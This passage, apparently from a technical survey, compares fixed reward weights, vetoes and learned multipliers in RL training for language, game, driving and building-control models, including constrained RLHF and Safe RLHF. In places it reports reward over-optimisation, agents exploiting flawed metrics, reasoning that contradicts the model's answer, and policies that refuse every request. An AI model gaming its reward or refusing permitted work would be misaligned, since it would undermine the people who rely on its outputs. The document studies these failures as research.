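At a weight of 1, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above the untrained model's 55.4 percent, but it also raised overruns from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. With GRPO, conditioning raised accuracy from 50.2 to 53.3 percent and overruns from 2.1 to 29.2 percent.

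Conditioning increases overruns because it puts the task above the guard, which then has no effect on questions the model can't yet answer. A veto instead gives the guard priority over the task. The effect of conditioning also depends on difficulty. On MATH, where the model solves over 90 percent of the problems, overruns rose only to 1.4 percent with GDPO and 2.7 percent with GRPO.

For GRPO, conditioning at full weight was no better than a lower ordinary weight. An ordinary weight of 0.25 gave the same 53.3 percent accuracy on AIME, with only 4.9 percent of responses over the limit. Its average across all five maths benchmarks was also slightly better, at 68.8 percent accuracy and 2.1 percent overruns, compared with 68.3 and 10.7 percent for conditioning. The case for conditioning is stronger with GDPO, where the conditioned reward gave 70.4 percent accuracy and 4.9 percent overruns in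 the same comparison, and the lower weight gave 69.3 and 1.6 percent. A designer would have to decide whether an extra 1.1 points of accuracy justify about three times as many overruns.

The AIME differences are also small. The test has 30 problems, so a gain of 4.6 points is between one and two problems, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs for the maths experiments. They also report no run trained on correctness alone, which would have shown how much the length reward reduced accuracy.

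They conclude that the model responds more consistently to changes in weight once the reward is conditioned. The GRPO results support this, since overruns rose with every cut in the weight. With GDPO, the first of the three cuts, from 1 to 0.75, produced nearly all the change.

Conditioning doesn't always lead to longer responses. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave shorter and more accurate responses when the length reward applied only to correct answers than when it applied to all answers. Training with a conditioned reward can still be unstable. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, two runs used the same bonus for short correct answers and differed only in their random starting point. One finished at 84.4 percent accuracy with 2,255 tokens per response, and the other collapsed to 59.6 percent with 591 tokens.

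### When training discourages a correct answer

A conditioned reward can still give a correct answer a negative advantage, because the advantage depends on the group average. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are correct and half of those are within the limit. The average total reward is (6 × 2 + 6 × 1) / 16 = 1.125, so a long correct answer, with a total of 1, has a negative advantage. When half the correct answers are long, this happens whenever more than two thirds of the group is correct. GDPO also gives the long correct answers in this group a slightly negative advantage.

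Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, proves that this reversal occurs above a pass rate of two thirds and reports seeing it while training a 10-billion-parameter model. The fix was a one-line clamp, which bounds a value. *DRPO* (2025) separates the learning signals for correct and wrong answers, so a length penalty can weaken the encouragement for a correct answer but never reverse it. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) compares lengths only among correct answers and scales the pressure to be short with the share of answers that are correct, so hard questions get less of it.

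### How GDPO fares with more rewards

Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write code, using a reward for passing tests and a conditioned length reward. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on the four test sets. They then added a third reward, for code that runs without errors. With it, the share of GDPO's programs with errors fell on every test set, from 13.2 to 2.5 percent in the best case, but its pass rate also fell on every set, by up to 3.3 points. GDPO still produced fewer errors and length overruns than GRPO, but its lead in pass rate almost vanished. The third reward was not conditioned on passing the tests, and code can run without errors and still give the wrong answer.

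Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to train an image generator on two rewards, one for human preference and one for following the prompt. Both scores improved, whereas training on either reward alone made the other score worse. Verma found that GDPO failed on the search agent and that a conditioned reward worked better.

### Learning the weight instead

Liu and colleagues chose every weight by hand. They could instead have set a limit, such as at most 10 percent of responses over 4,000 tokens, and used a learned multiplier to weight length against accuracy. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) combines GRPO with learned multipliers, and researchers have since used GDPO as a baseline for constrained training.

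*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a multiplier, λ, to length, using the same collection of maths problems. It sets a budget B for the average number of tokens. A response of L tokens loses λ · (L − B) / B if it exceeds the budget and nothing otherwise. Training updates λ after each batch, based on the average length. To protect long correct answers, the paper caps λ at B / (L_max − B), where L_max is the longest response allowed. With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1. At that cap, the longest correct answer scores 1 − 1 = 0, so no correct answer can score below a wrong one.

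The table shows averages over four maths benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained on these problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO without a length term | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| Budget of 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

The budget controlled length much more finely than the ordinary weights in Liu and Dong's sweep, and the last three rows differ only in the budget. The shape of the penalty still mattered, because an earlier version that gave responses under the budget a bonus for being shorter made the model collapse into extremely short, useless outputs. *LACONIC* also compares the budget with two conditioned rewards, Efficient-Reasoning and L1-Max, in which a shorter response earns more only if its answer is correct. Efficient-Reasoning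 reached 47.2 percent accuracy with 3,277 tokens and L1-Max reached 45.4 percent with 2,231, while the budget of 1,500 gave higher accuracy with fewer tokens than either. But these two rewards grade length on a sliding scale, whereas Liu and Dong's has a single threshold, and the budget limits average length rather than the share of long responses. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a learned multiplier would preserve more accuracy than Liu and Dong's conditioned reward at the same rate of overruns.

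## Game agents and driving models: tuned penalties against constraints

A designer can often find a workable weight for a single length guard in a few training runs. But a video-game character may have to meet several requirements at once, and each one multiplies the number of weight combinations to try. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) tested how often such a search succeeds and whether learned multipliers can replace it.

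### Searching for penalty weights

The agent must cross an arena to reach a goal tile. It earns 1 point for arriving and smaller amounts for getting closer. It should also look at a marker at least 90 percent of the time, stay out of lava 99 percent of the time, and keep its energy above a minimum 99 percent of the time. The weighted reward subtracts a fixed penalty for each time step on which the agent looks away, stands in lava or runs low on energy.

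Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained one agent per combination of values, each for 3 million steps.

| Requirements | Combinations tried | Agents that met the requirements and did well at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker barely interferes with walking to the goal, so penalties from 0.1 to 2 all worked. Avoiding lava interferes much more, and most agents trained with both penalties either broke a requirement or did badly at reaching the goal.

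The search was coarse and tested each combination of weights only once, so it may have missed some that work. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search strategy would help. But the number of combinations grows sevenfold with each added requirement, and a smaller share of them works.

### Requirements stated as rates

They instead set a limit for each requirement and let training determine the weights, using the multipliers described earlier. They changed the standard method in three ways.

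They first restricted the costs to yes-or-no tests, so that each average cost is the share of time the agent spends on the behaviour. A designer can then write the limit as a rate, such as "in lava at most 1 percent of the time". A sensible limit is hard to guess for other kinds of cost, so some earlier researchers had to train an agent without constraints first to see what range the costs fell in.

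The second change stops the multipliers from growing without bound. Each requirement k has an adjustable number z_k, and its multiplier is

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

where K is the number of requirements and z_0 is a constant that belongs to the task reward. The task gets whatever weight is left, so all the weights add up to 1. With two requirements and every z at 0, each weight is a third. If the agent keeps breaking the first requirement until z_1 reaches 5, that requirement has a weight of 0.987, and the task and the other requirement have less than 0.007 each.

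To test this, the researchers gave an agent an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. An ordinary multiplier kept growing until training became unstable and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable with weights that add up to 1.

The third change concerns the task itself. Roy and colleagues added a speed limit and a requirement to stay on the ground at least 60 percent of the time, bringing the total to five requirements. The agent could learn to meet each one separately while still doing the task. With all five, it met the requirements but failed at the task entirely, because the multipliers left almost no weight for the task reward while any requirement was unmet.

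They therefore made success a constraint too, requiring the agent to reach its goal in at least 99 percent of episodes. An agent that never reaches the goal learns little from this constraint, but the task reward also gives it small amounts for getting closer. So they weighted the task reward by the success multiplier whenever that multiplier was larger than the weight left over for the task reward. On average over five training runs, the agent then met all five requirements and reached its goal.

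The method also worked on a much larger map with buildings, mountains and pads that launch the agent into the air. This test had four requirements and took up to 50 million steps. The designers asked for success in only 80 percent of episodes, so they still had to adjust the limits to the task's difficulty.

Some fixed weights might still have worked, since each agent in the weight search trained for only 3 million steps, compared with 10 million for the agents with five constraints. The difference in total training is clearer, because the search over three penalties used about a billion steps without finding an acceptable agent.

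*Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) makes a smaller comparison, with the same training algorithm and 30 runs for each method. A team of agents has to collect data and then move to set final positions. The agents finished in an average of 18.1 steps with a learned multiplier on the final-position requirement, 27.8 with no penalty, and 105.8 with a large fixed penalty for failing. A badly chosen penalty can therefore be worse than none, although a smaller one might have done better.

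### Why multipliers misbehave when rewards are combined first

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, which shares two authors with the game study, brings the same yes-or-no costs and multipliers to GRPO. The simplest way to do this is to compute λ_R · R − λ_1 · C_1 − λ_2 · C_2 for each output, where C_1 and C_2 are the costs, and then normalise the totals within the group. The paper proves that this changes the multipliers. The effective weight of each component becomes

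λ_k · σ_k / σ_S

where σ_k is the standard deviation of that component within the group and σ_S is the standard deviation of the totals. As with fixed weights, a component that varies a lot counts for more than its multiplier suggests. Suppose a driving model has the following multipliers, and the three components vary independently.

| Component | Multiplier | Standard deviation in the group | Effective weight |
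|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| Collisions | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Leaving the road | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

The task reward has three times the multiplier of either cost but less influence than either. If training doubles only the collision multiplier, to 0.4, the effective weight of collisions rises by only a third, to 0.86, and the other two effective weights fall by a third, because σ_S has grown. The standard deviations also differ between groups, so the same multipliers have different effects on different prompts.

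The remedy is to normalise each term separately, as GDPO does, and apply the multipliers afterwards, so that each effective weight equals its multiplier. The paper acknowledges that this no longer maximises the original Lagrangian exactly, because it scales up rare violations and scales down common ones. This rescaling matters less for a learned multiplier than for a fixed weight, because training keeps adjusting the multiplier until the measured rate meets the limit. The method only requires that a higher multiplier lead to stronger enforcement.

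The researchers first compared the two versions on a small grid with lava tiles and a battery that runs down. The limits allowed the agent to break each requirement 1 percent of the time. When rewards were combined before normalisation, the agent almost stopped breaking either requirement early in training, even though the multipliers were small, and its results varied more between runs. With separate normalisation, it used the allowance to reach the goal more often. Combining rewards first also distorted the effect of fixed weights, so that even a weight of 0.01 on lava nearly eliminated contact with it.

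### Weights, vetoes and multipliers in driving

The main test used NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark built from recorded traffic. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters takes a scene as input and outputs a path for the next four seconds. The benchmark applies four yes-or-no checks: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, and obeying traffic lights. It multiplies their results by a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar qualities. Failing any check therefore reduces the scene's score to 0, unless the human driver in the recording failed the same check.

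The first stage of the test uses real scenes. The second uses synthetic scenes in which the car starts out of position, so the model has to correct its course.

The researchers took a model that had already learned to imitate human drivers and trained it on about 11,000 further scenes with several rewards. One weighted sum gave equal weights of 0.25 to collisions, the drivable area, direction and the average of the other qualities. A second used weights chosen to address the model's weaknesses, with 0.8 for the drivable area, 0.1 for collisions, and 0.05 each for direction and the average. A third reward was the benchmark score, in which each check acts as a veto. The constrained versions maximised the average of the other qualities, subject to passing each of three checks at least 99 percent of the time. They omitted traffic lights, which the model almost always obeyed.

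| Training | On the drivable area, first stage | Progress, first stage | Score, first stage | Score, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal weights, rewards combined first | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal weights, normalised separately | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Tuned weights, rewards combined first | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.463 | 0.350 |
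| Tuned weights, normalised separately | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Product with vetoes | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Multipliers, rewards combined first | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Multipliers, normalised separately | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Training on each weighted sum lowered the model's score. The models drove further but left the road and caused collisions more often. The tuned weights gave the drivable area 16 times the weight of progress and comfort, but compliance still fell from 79 to 64 percent when rewards were combined first.

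GRPO's rescaling may explain this. If all 16 sampled paths for a scene pass every check, they differ only in progress and comfort, so rescaling cancels the weight of 0.05 and the model learns to drive further as if that were the only goal. With separate normalisation, which keeps the weight at 0.05, compliance fell only to 76.5 percent.

The failure of the vetoes is more surprising, because the training reward used the same formula as the test score. The researchers attribute the failure to a lost learning signal. A path that leaves the road scores 0, and so does one that leaves the road and hits a car, so the model gets no credit for correcting only one of the two faults. If all 16 paths fail a check, the model learns nothing from the scene.

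A missing signal could explain why the score didn't improve, but not why it fell from 0.651 to 0.612. The model also made more progress than before, while the share of scenes without an at-fault collision fell from 95.3 to 89.7 percent. The test scenes are harder than most of the training scenes, so the model may have learned to drive further where that was safe and then done the same where it wasn't. PPO scored lower still with the same reward, at 0.589.

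Learned multipliers raised the first-stage score to 0.743 with combined rewards and 0.774 with separate normalisation. With separate normalisation, training first put most of the weight on staying on the drivable area. It shifted weight to collisions at around step 2,500, when the drivable-area limit was met and collisions increased. The model made somewhat less progress as a result. It also stayed on the drivable area in only 92.8 percent of the first-stage test scenes, so meeting a limit in training doesn't guarantee meeting it in harder conditions.

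PPO-Lagrangian, which combines multipliers with PPO instead of GRPO, scored lower than the GRPO version in the first stage but highest of all the trained models in the second. It caused fewer at-fault collisions in both stages but made less progress. It also requires training a second 3-billion-parameter network to estimate future rewards. Since multipliers greatly improved on the vetoed reward with both PPO and GRPO, most of the gain doesn't depend on the training algorithm. All these models still scored below a rule-based planner with privileged information about the scene, which reached 0.834 in the first stage and 0.687 in the second.

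### Short answers as the goal and correctness as the limit

The same paper reverses the usual roles of task and guard in a test on school arithmetic. The main objective was a short response, and the constraints were correctness, the required format and a whole-number answer.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9% correct, 297 tokens | 77.0%, 330 | 76.8%, 127 |
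| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4%, 347 | 64.2%, 753 | 89.1%, 328 |
| Multipliers, rewards combined first | 64.0%, 247 | 75.1%, 335 | 73.1%, 120 |
| Multipliers, normalised separately | 71.2%, 293 | 80.2%, 350 | 88.7%, 257 |

Constrained GRPO's largest gain over GDPO was at 7 billion parameters, where its correctness was 0.887 and GDPO's was 0.768. But its responses were also twice as long, so GDPO with a lower weight on length might have reached a similar result. The smallest model gives stronger evidence, because constrained GRPO was 8 points more accurate there at almost the same length. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate than constrained GRPO at 7 billion parameters, with longer responses, but much worse at the two smaller sizes.

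Multipliers alone were not enough here. When the rewards were combined first, the constrained method was less accurate than GDPO at the two larger sizes.

### Fixed against learned multipliers

*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the multipliers stay fixed and everything else remains the same, which neither the driving test nor the arithmetic test did. It used a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about where things are in a picture. With rewards only for correct answers and the required format, accuracy rose from 57.7 to 65.1 percent over 1,000 steps, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 7.4 to 26.1 percent. In one example, the model reasoned that the answer was a lamp and then answered "box".

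The researchers added three constraints. The reasoning had to support the answer at least 95 percent of the time, an average of 95 percent of its claims about the picture had to be accurate, and the boxes the model drew around objects had to overlap enough with the correct ones. A judge model checked the first two. The researchers also tried combining some of these scores into one reward by adding or multiplying them.

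| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning contradicts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Extra scores added to the reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Extra scores multiplied into the reward | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Fixed multipliers of 1, normalised separately | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Learned multipliers, normalised separately | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Fixed multipliers produced almost all the improvement in consistency and more than half the gain in accuracy. Kancheti and colleagues credit this mainly to separate normalisation. But the added and multiplied versions used only two of the three extra scores, so normalisation may not explain the whole difference.

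Learning the multipliers raised accuracy by another 0.8 points, but contradictions became slightly more common. With test sets of this size, each average has a sampling error of roughly 0.8 points, so the accuracy gain is uncertain. The team also tried only one fixed setting, and a better one might have matched the learned multipliers.

In the driving test, learned multipliers made a much larger difference, raising the first-stage score from 0.623 to 0.774 with separate normalisation. The balance between progress and safety matters a great deal because the two often conflict in traffic. A rough weight was good enough for consistent reasoning, perhaps because such reasoning rarely conflicts with a correct answer.

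### Whether better-tuned penalties would catch up

The driving study tried only two sets of weights. With separate normalisation, moving from equal to tuned weights raised the first-stage score by 0.133, so further tuning might have raised it more. Each run took about 20 hours on eight processors, so a long search would take a lot of computing time. A run with the final multipliers as fixed weights would have been a useful extra baseline.

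Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) tuned a penalty more carefully in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* The task is to heat and cool buildings so that rooms stay comfortable, while using little energy and producing little carbon. Their first controller is a planner that predicts the effect of each action and either rules out actions that would make a room uncomfortable or subtracts a penalty for them.

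A penalty gives the same result as the hard constraint once its weight exceeds the shadow price, which is how much energy and carbon the controller could save by allowing one more unit of discomfort. The best penalty on the 30 training scenarios scored 0.2 percent better than the constraint there, but 3.9 percent worse on 48 new buildings and 11.6 percent worse in Phoenix, because the shadow price varies with the building and climate. A weight ten times higher matched the constraint on both sets.

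A planner can use a very large penalty safely because it only compares predicted outcomes. A policy that learns by trial and error may not learn well with one, as the data-harvesting agents showed. Chen and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, using the benchmark's own weight on comfort as a fixed penalty. This weight was about four times the estimated shadow price, which in theory was high enough. But the policy did not learn to keep rooms comfortable, while a policy with a learned multiplier did after long training.

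Constraints can also be the wrong choice. When the researchers rescored the planner's results as if comfort mattered very little, the penalty beat the constraint by up to 28 percent. A strict limit makes the controller use energy on comfort even when saving that energy is worth more. A strict length limit has the same problem if a designer would accept a longer answer in return for enough extra quality.

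### Choosing limits that training can reach

Multipliers remove the need to choose weights, but designers still have to choose the limits. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) argues that rates are more intuitive than weights and recommends constraints as the default. Roy concedes that training takes longer because the multipliers have to adapt, but expects designers to save more time by redesigning the reward less often.

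In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers set the minimum correctness at 75, 90 or 95 percent, depending on the size of the model, because too high a minimum could be impossible to meet. Before training each model, they needed to know roughly how well it could do. The models met these minimums on the training questions but fell 4 to 10 percentage points short on the test questions.

Limits that are each reasonable can also be impossible to meet together. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* warns that one impossible limit can stall progress on all the others. Making the weights sum to 1 keeps training stable in this case, but the impossible limit then gets nearly all the weight.

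*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) describes a case in which training did not meet its target for satisfying a constraint. The model controls a hybrid vehicle's power over 3,605 time steps, and the battery must finish within 0.2 percentage points of 55 percent charge. The target was to meet this requirement on 99 percent of trips. The paper's method, which combines a multiplier with a ranking of successful and failed trips, averaged 75.4 percent late in training, compared with 27.4 percent for a standard PPO-Lagrangian method.

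The multiplier stayed near its cap of 350 for most of the training. A multiplier stuck at its cap acts as a fixed weight, and the researchers had to tune the cap by hand, although multipliers are supposed to replace manual weight tuning. In single runs, the success rate was 39.8 percent with a cap of 100, 79.7 percent with 350 and 49.2 percent with 1,000.

### Requirements that are hard to measure

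Constraints depend as much as penalties do on the test that detects the behaviour. A limit on at-fault collisions gives a driving model no reason to avoid a crash that the test classes as someone else's fault. Roy acknowledges that yes-or-no tests can't capture every behaviour, such as a game agent playing in an entertaining way. People disagree about what is entertaining, so a designer has to substitute things a program can count, and the agent can score well on those without being entertaining.

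A constraint may do less damage than a penalty if the flaw in the test matters only at extremes. A penalty for looking away from the marker keeps pushing the agent towards 100 percent, while a constraint stops pushing at 90 percent. But if the agent can't satisfy the constraint by behaving as intended, the multiplier keeps rising, and so does the incentive to exploit the flaw.

Kancheti and colleagues anticipated that a model could meet the limits on consistent reasoning and accurate claims by giving wrong answers with coherent, accurate explanations. They therefore counted the consistency and accuracy scores only for correct answers, as a conditioned reward does.

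## Constraints in training from human preferences

In the game and driving experiments, a program could count how often the agent broke a requirement. In RLHF, the scores only approximate human judgement, and they become less reliable as training pushes them higher. Some researchers have therefore limited the reward itself, so that the policy stops raising a score once it no longer reflects quality.

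### Where a reward stops helping

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues were the first to study this problem for rewards made of several parts, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. The reward was a weighted sum of two scores. METEOR compares the model's wording with that of the line a person wrote. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same purpose, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

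The researchers measured quality by averaging six other automatic measures, three for closeness to the human line and three for diversity, rather than using human ratings. They picked measures that would fall when training pushed METEOR or intent too far, not ones known to match human preferences. The experiment therefore shows how well each method handles a known conflict between reward and quality, but not whether people would prefer the text.

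"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" reports that when a model was trained on the METEOR score or the intent score alone, without a KL penalty, its evaluation score rose and then fell. The paper calls the turning point the proxy point, beyond which a higher reward means lower quality.

The proxy points shift when the components are correlated. Training on METEOR also changes the intent score, so a METEOR-only run covers only some of the possible pairs of scores. The METEOR score at which evaluation peaks in that run depends on how the intent score changed, and the best pair may not occur in a run on either component alone. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both components, and used its highest point to set the targets. These targets worked better than those found for each component separately.

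### Holding each reward near its target

They compared several ways of using these points. The main constrained runs had targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

| Method | What training maximises | Treatment of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum, with a KL penalty | None |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness to the targets, with fixed weights | Squared penalty for missing them |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum | Each score at most its target |
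| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Each score at least its target |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Each score equal to its target |

In ξ-PPO, each reward component has a multiplier that can range from −1 to 1. The target for the intent score is 0.48. While the score is below the target, its multiplier rises and training pushes the score up. Above the target, the multiplier falls, and once it is negative, training pushes the score back down, so a component that was part of the task becomes a guard term.

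Over five runs per method, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The intent score drifted past its target under μ-PPO, which may explain the difference. All-PPO did worse than both, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable multipliers. When they trained three times as long, ξ-PPO held up better than ordinary PPO, whose weights they had chosen for the original training length.

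The researchers chose the best fixed weights from 10 runs and also used 10 runs to find the proxy points, which served as targets for the constrained methods. Each run took 8 to 10 hours on one A100 processor, so each search took 80 to 100 hours. The constrained methods therefore replaced the search over weights with a search over targets, which was needed because setting the targets 10 percent too low or too high reduced the final score.

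A version that uses less compute adjusts the targets within a single run of about 20 hours. It trains until the policy reaches one pair of targets, measures the evaluation score, and uses the result to choose the next pair. This worked well only when the starting targets were close to the untrained model's scores. With just two components, the range of achievable targets was also small.

Every version of the method needs some measure of the true quality that the reward only approximates. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model, but still finds the proxy point by comparing that model with a second one that stands in for true quality. Outside such experiments, people would have to rate outputs during training to provide that measure.

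### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used a constraint to balance helpfulness against harm. Annotators labelled each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave one overall preference.

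The researchers fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost is meant to be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost c at or below a limit d. The multiplier λ follows the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (c − d)

where α is a step size and c is a moving average over recent batches. Using the logarithm keeps λ positive. In the later rounds of training, α was 0.04 and d was −3. If the average cost is −1, a multiplier of 1 rises by about 8 percent in one update, but a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only 0.8 percent. A multiplier that has fallen a long way is therefore slow to recover. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same rule for models that also take images.

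Harmlessness is only partly like a guard against degenerate text. Developers want it for its own sake, whereas they penalise repetition only because it signals failure. A detailed answer to "How to become a serial killer" is harmful but not degenerate, since it does what a helpfulness score rewards. Rewarding harmlessness alone can also produce a degenerate policy, refusing every request, which the helpfulness reward guards against. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how multipliers behave, but weaker evidence of how much reward a designer should give up to prevent padding or loops.

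Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds. In each round they collected new responses and annotations, fitted new reward and cost models, and trained the policy again. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers. The share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. Human comparisons also showed large gains in helpfulness and harmlessness. These improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also added new data.

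A narrower test replaced the learned multiplier with a fixed weight on the cost, set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with those of the original model. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but smaller improvements than the learned multiplier. Since only those two values fell in the useful range, a finer search might have found a fixed weight that matched the learned multiplier.

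### A fixed penalty that applies only above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the multiplier is unnecessary. They maximise

E[R] − w · max(0, E[C] − d)

where R is the reward, C is the cost and w is a fixed weight. Unlike the penalty in an ordinary weighted sum, this one is zero within the limit and grows only with the excess above it.

Policies A and C from the earlier example show why this can work. Their ideal mixture earns 6.4 and exactly meets the limit of 4 percent, but no ordinary weight makes it the only best choice. With the new penalty, the mixture still scores 6.4 and C still scores 4, while A, which earns 10 but exceeds the limit by 6 points, scores 10 − 6w. The mixture therefore scores highest at every weight above 0.6. Above that weight, exceeding the limit adds more penalty than reward, and staying further below it gains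 nothing, so the designer doesn't need to find an exact weight.

Pandit and colleagues prove a version that does not require knowing this threshold. If rewards lie between −M and M, a weight of at least M / ε ensures that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. Their proof relies on an unstated assumption that the best policy within the limit has an average reward of zero or more. Without that assumption, the argument still works if the minimum weight is doubled. The guarantee applies only to the best policy under this objective, which training may not find.

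In one of the researchers' tests, every response was safe with a penalty weight of 30, but helpfulness dropped sharply. In theory, an unnecessarily large weight should do no harm, because the penalty is zero when the average cost is within the limit. But training estimates that average from small batches, so a policy within the limit can still incur the full penalty whenever a batch exceeds it. A larger weight makes each correction stronger. The researchers chose a weight of 20 for their main runs by experiment, and acknowledge that the right value depends on the task.

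They also replaced the cost model, which they say reacted to alarming words instead of meaning. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained a policy with each combination. Human evaluators judged the policies' responses to the researchers' own prompts and to JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

| Cost model | Method | Own prompts: safe | Own prompts: safe and helpful | JailbreakBench: safe | JailbreakBench: safe and helpful |
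|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty did better with either cost model. With the old cost model, it raised the share of safe responses by 6.3 points on the first set of prompts and 10.5 on the second. Changing only the cost model raised the share more, by 11.3 and 14.0 points. Making both changes worked much better than making either alone, perhaps partly because the new cost lies between 0 and 1. With costs that small, the update rule in *Safe RLHF* changes the multiplier slowly unless the designer raises the step size, and a stronger multiplier might have narrowed the difference.

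It is also unclear whether the penalty ever switched off. The listed limits are −0.4 and −0.5, but a cost between 0 and 1 can never be that low. If the limits are really negative, the penalty was active in every batch, and the objective was an ordinary weighted sum with a weight of 20. If the minus sign is only a convention, a policy could meet the limit with 40 percent of its responses clearly unsafe, so the limit alone would not explain a policy with over 90 percent safe responses.

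In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts, human evaluators preferred the new method to Safe RLHF 59 percent of the time for harmlessness and 54 percent for helpfulness, counting ties as half, although the paper's summary gives about 60 percent for both. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model labelled 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe, but Dai and colleagues reported that a version trained on all three rounds classified 86 percent of responses correctly.

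### Why multipliers oscillate

A learned multiplier can make a policy swing between breaking its limit and being too cautious, as policies A and C showed. Delay widens the swings because the multiplier keeps changing while the policy is still adjusting, so the multiplier can overshoot. In one All-PPO run by Moskovitz and colleagues, the multipliers and both reward scores swung widely throughout training. They warn that averaging over several runs can hide such swings, and that targets in the middle of a score's range make them worse.

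Li and colleagues show the mechanism in a simple problem where one variable is updated to raise the product a · x · y and the other to lower it. With a step size of α, updating both at once moves them around the solution, and each step multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + α²a²). If α · a is 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5 percent per step, but after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as large.

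Anticipating updates replace the multiplier's current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. If the excess cost has just fallen from 3 to 2, the update uses 1 instead of 2, because the violation is already shrinking. In a test with two possible responses, the starting policy was already the best one within the limit. Ordinary updates kept oscillating around it, while the anticipating updates settled.

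They then trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. The new updates led to higher reward and better safety scores than ordinary ones. But the team chose large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times the one used in *Safe RLHF*, and the multiplier's step size was at least 12 times as large. The test shows that anticipation helps when training is unstable, but it doesn't show that training is typically unstable. The scores also came from the models used in training, with no human evaluation.

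Designers of thermostats and other controllers face the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a remedy that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020. An ordinary multiplier accumulates past violations, and they added terms for the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing, which reduces overshoot. A simpler safeguard is to cap the multiplier, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does in a convergence test on Pythia-70m, a model with only 70 million parameters.

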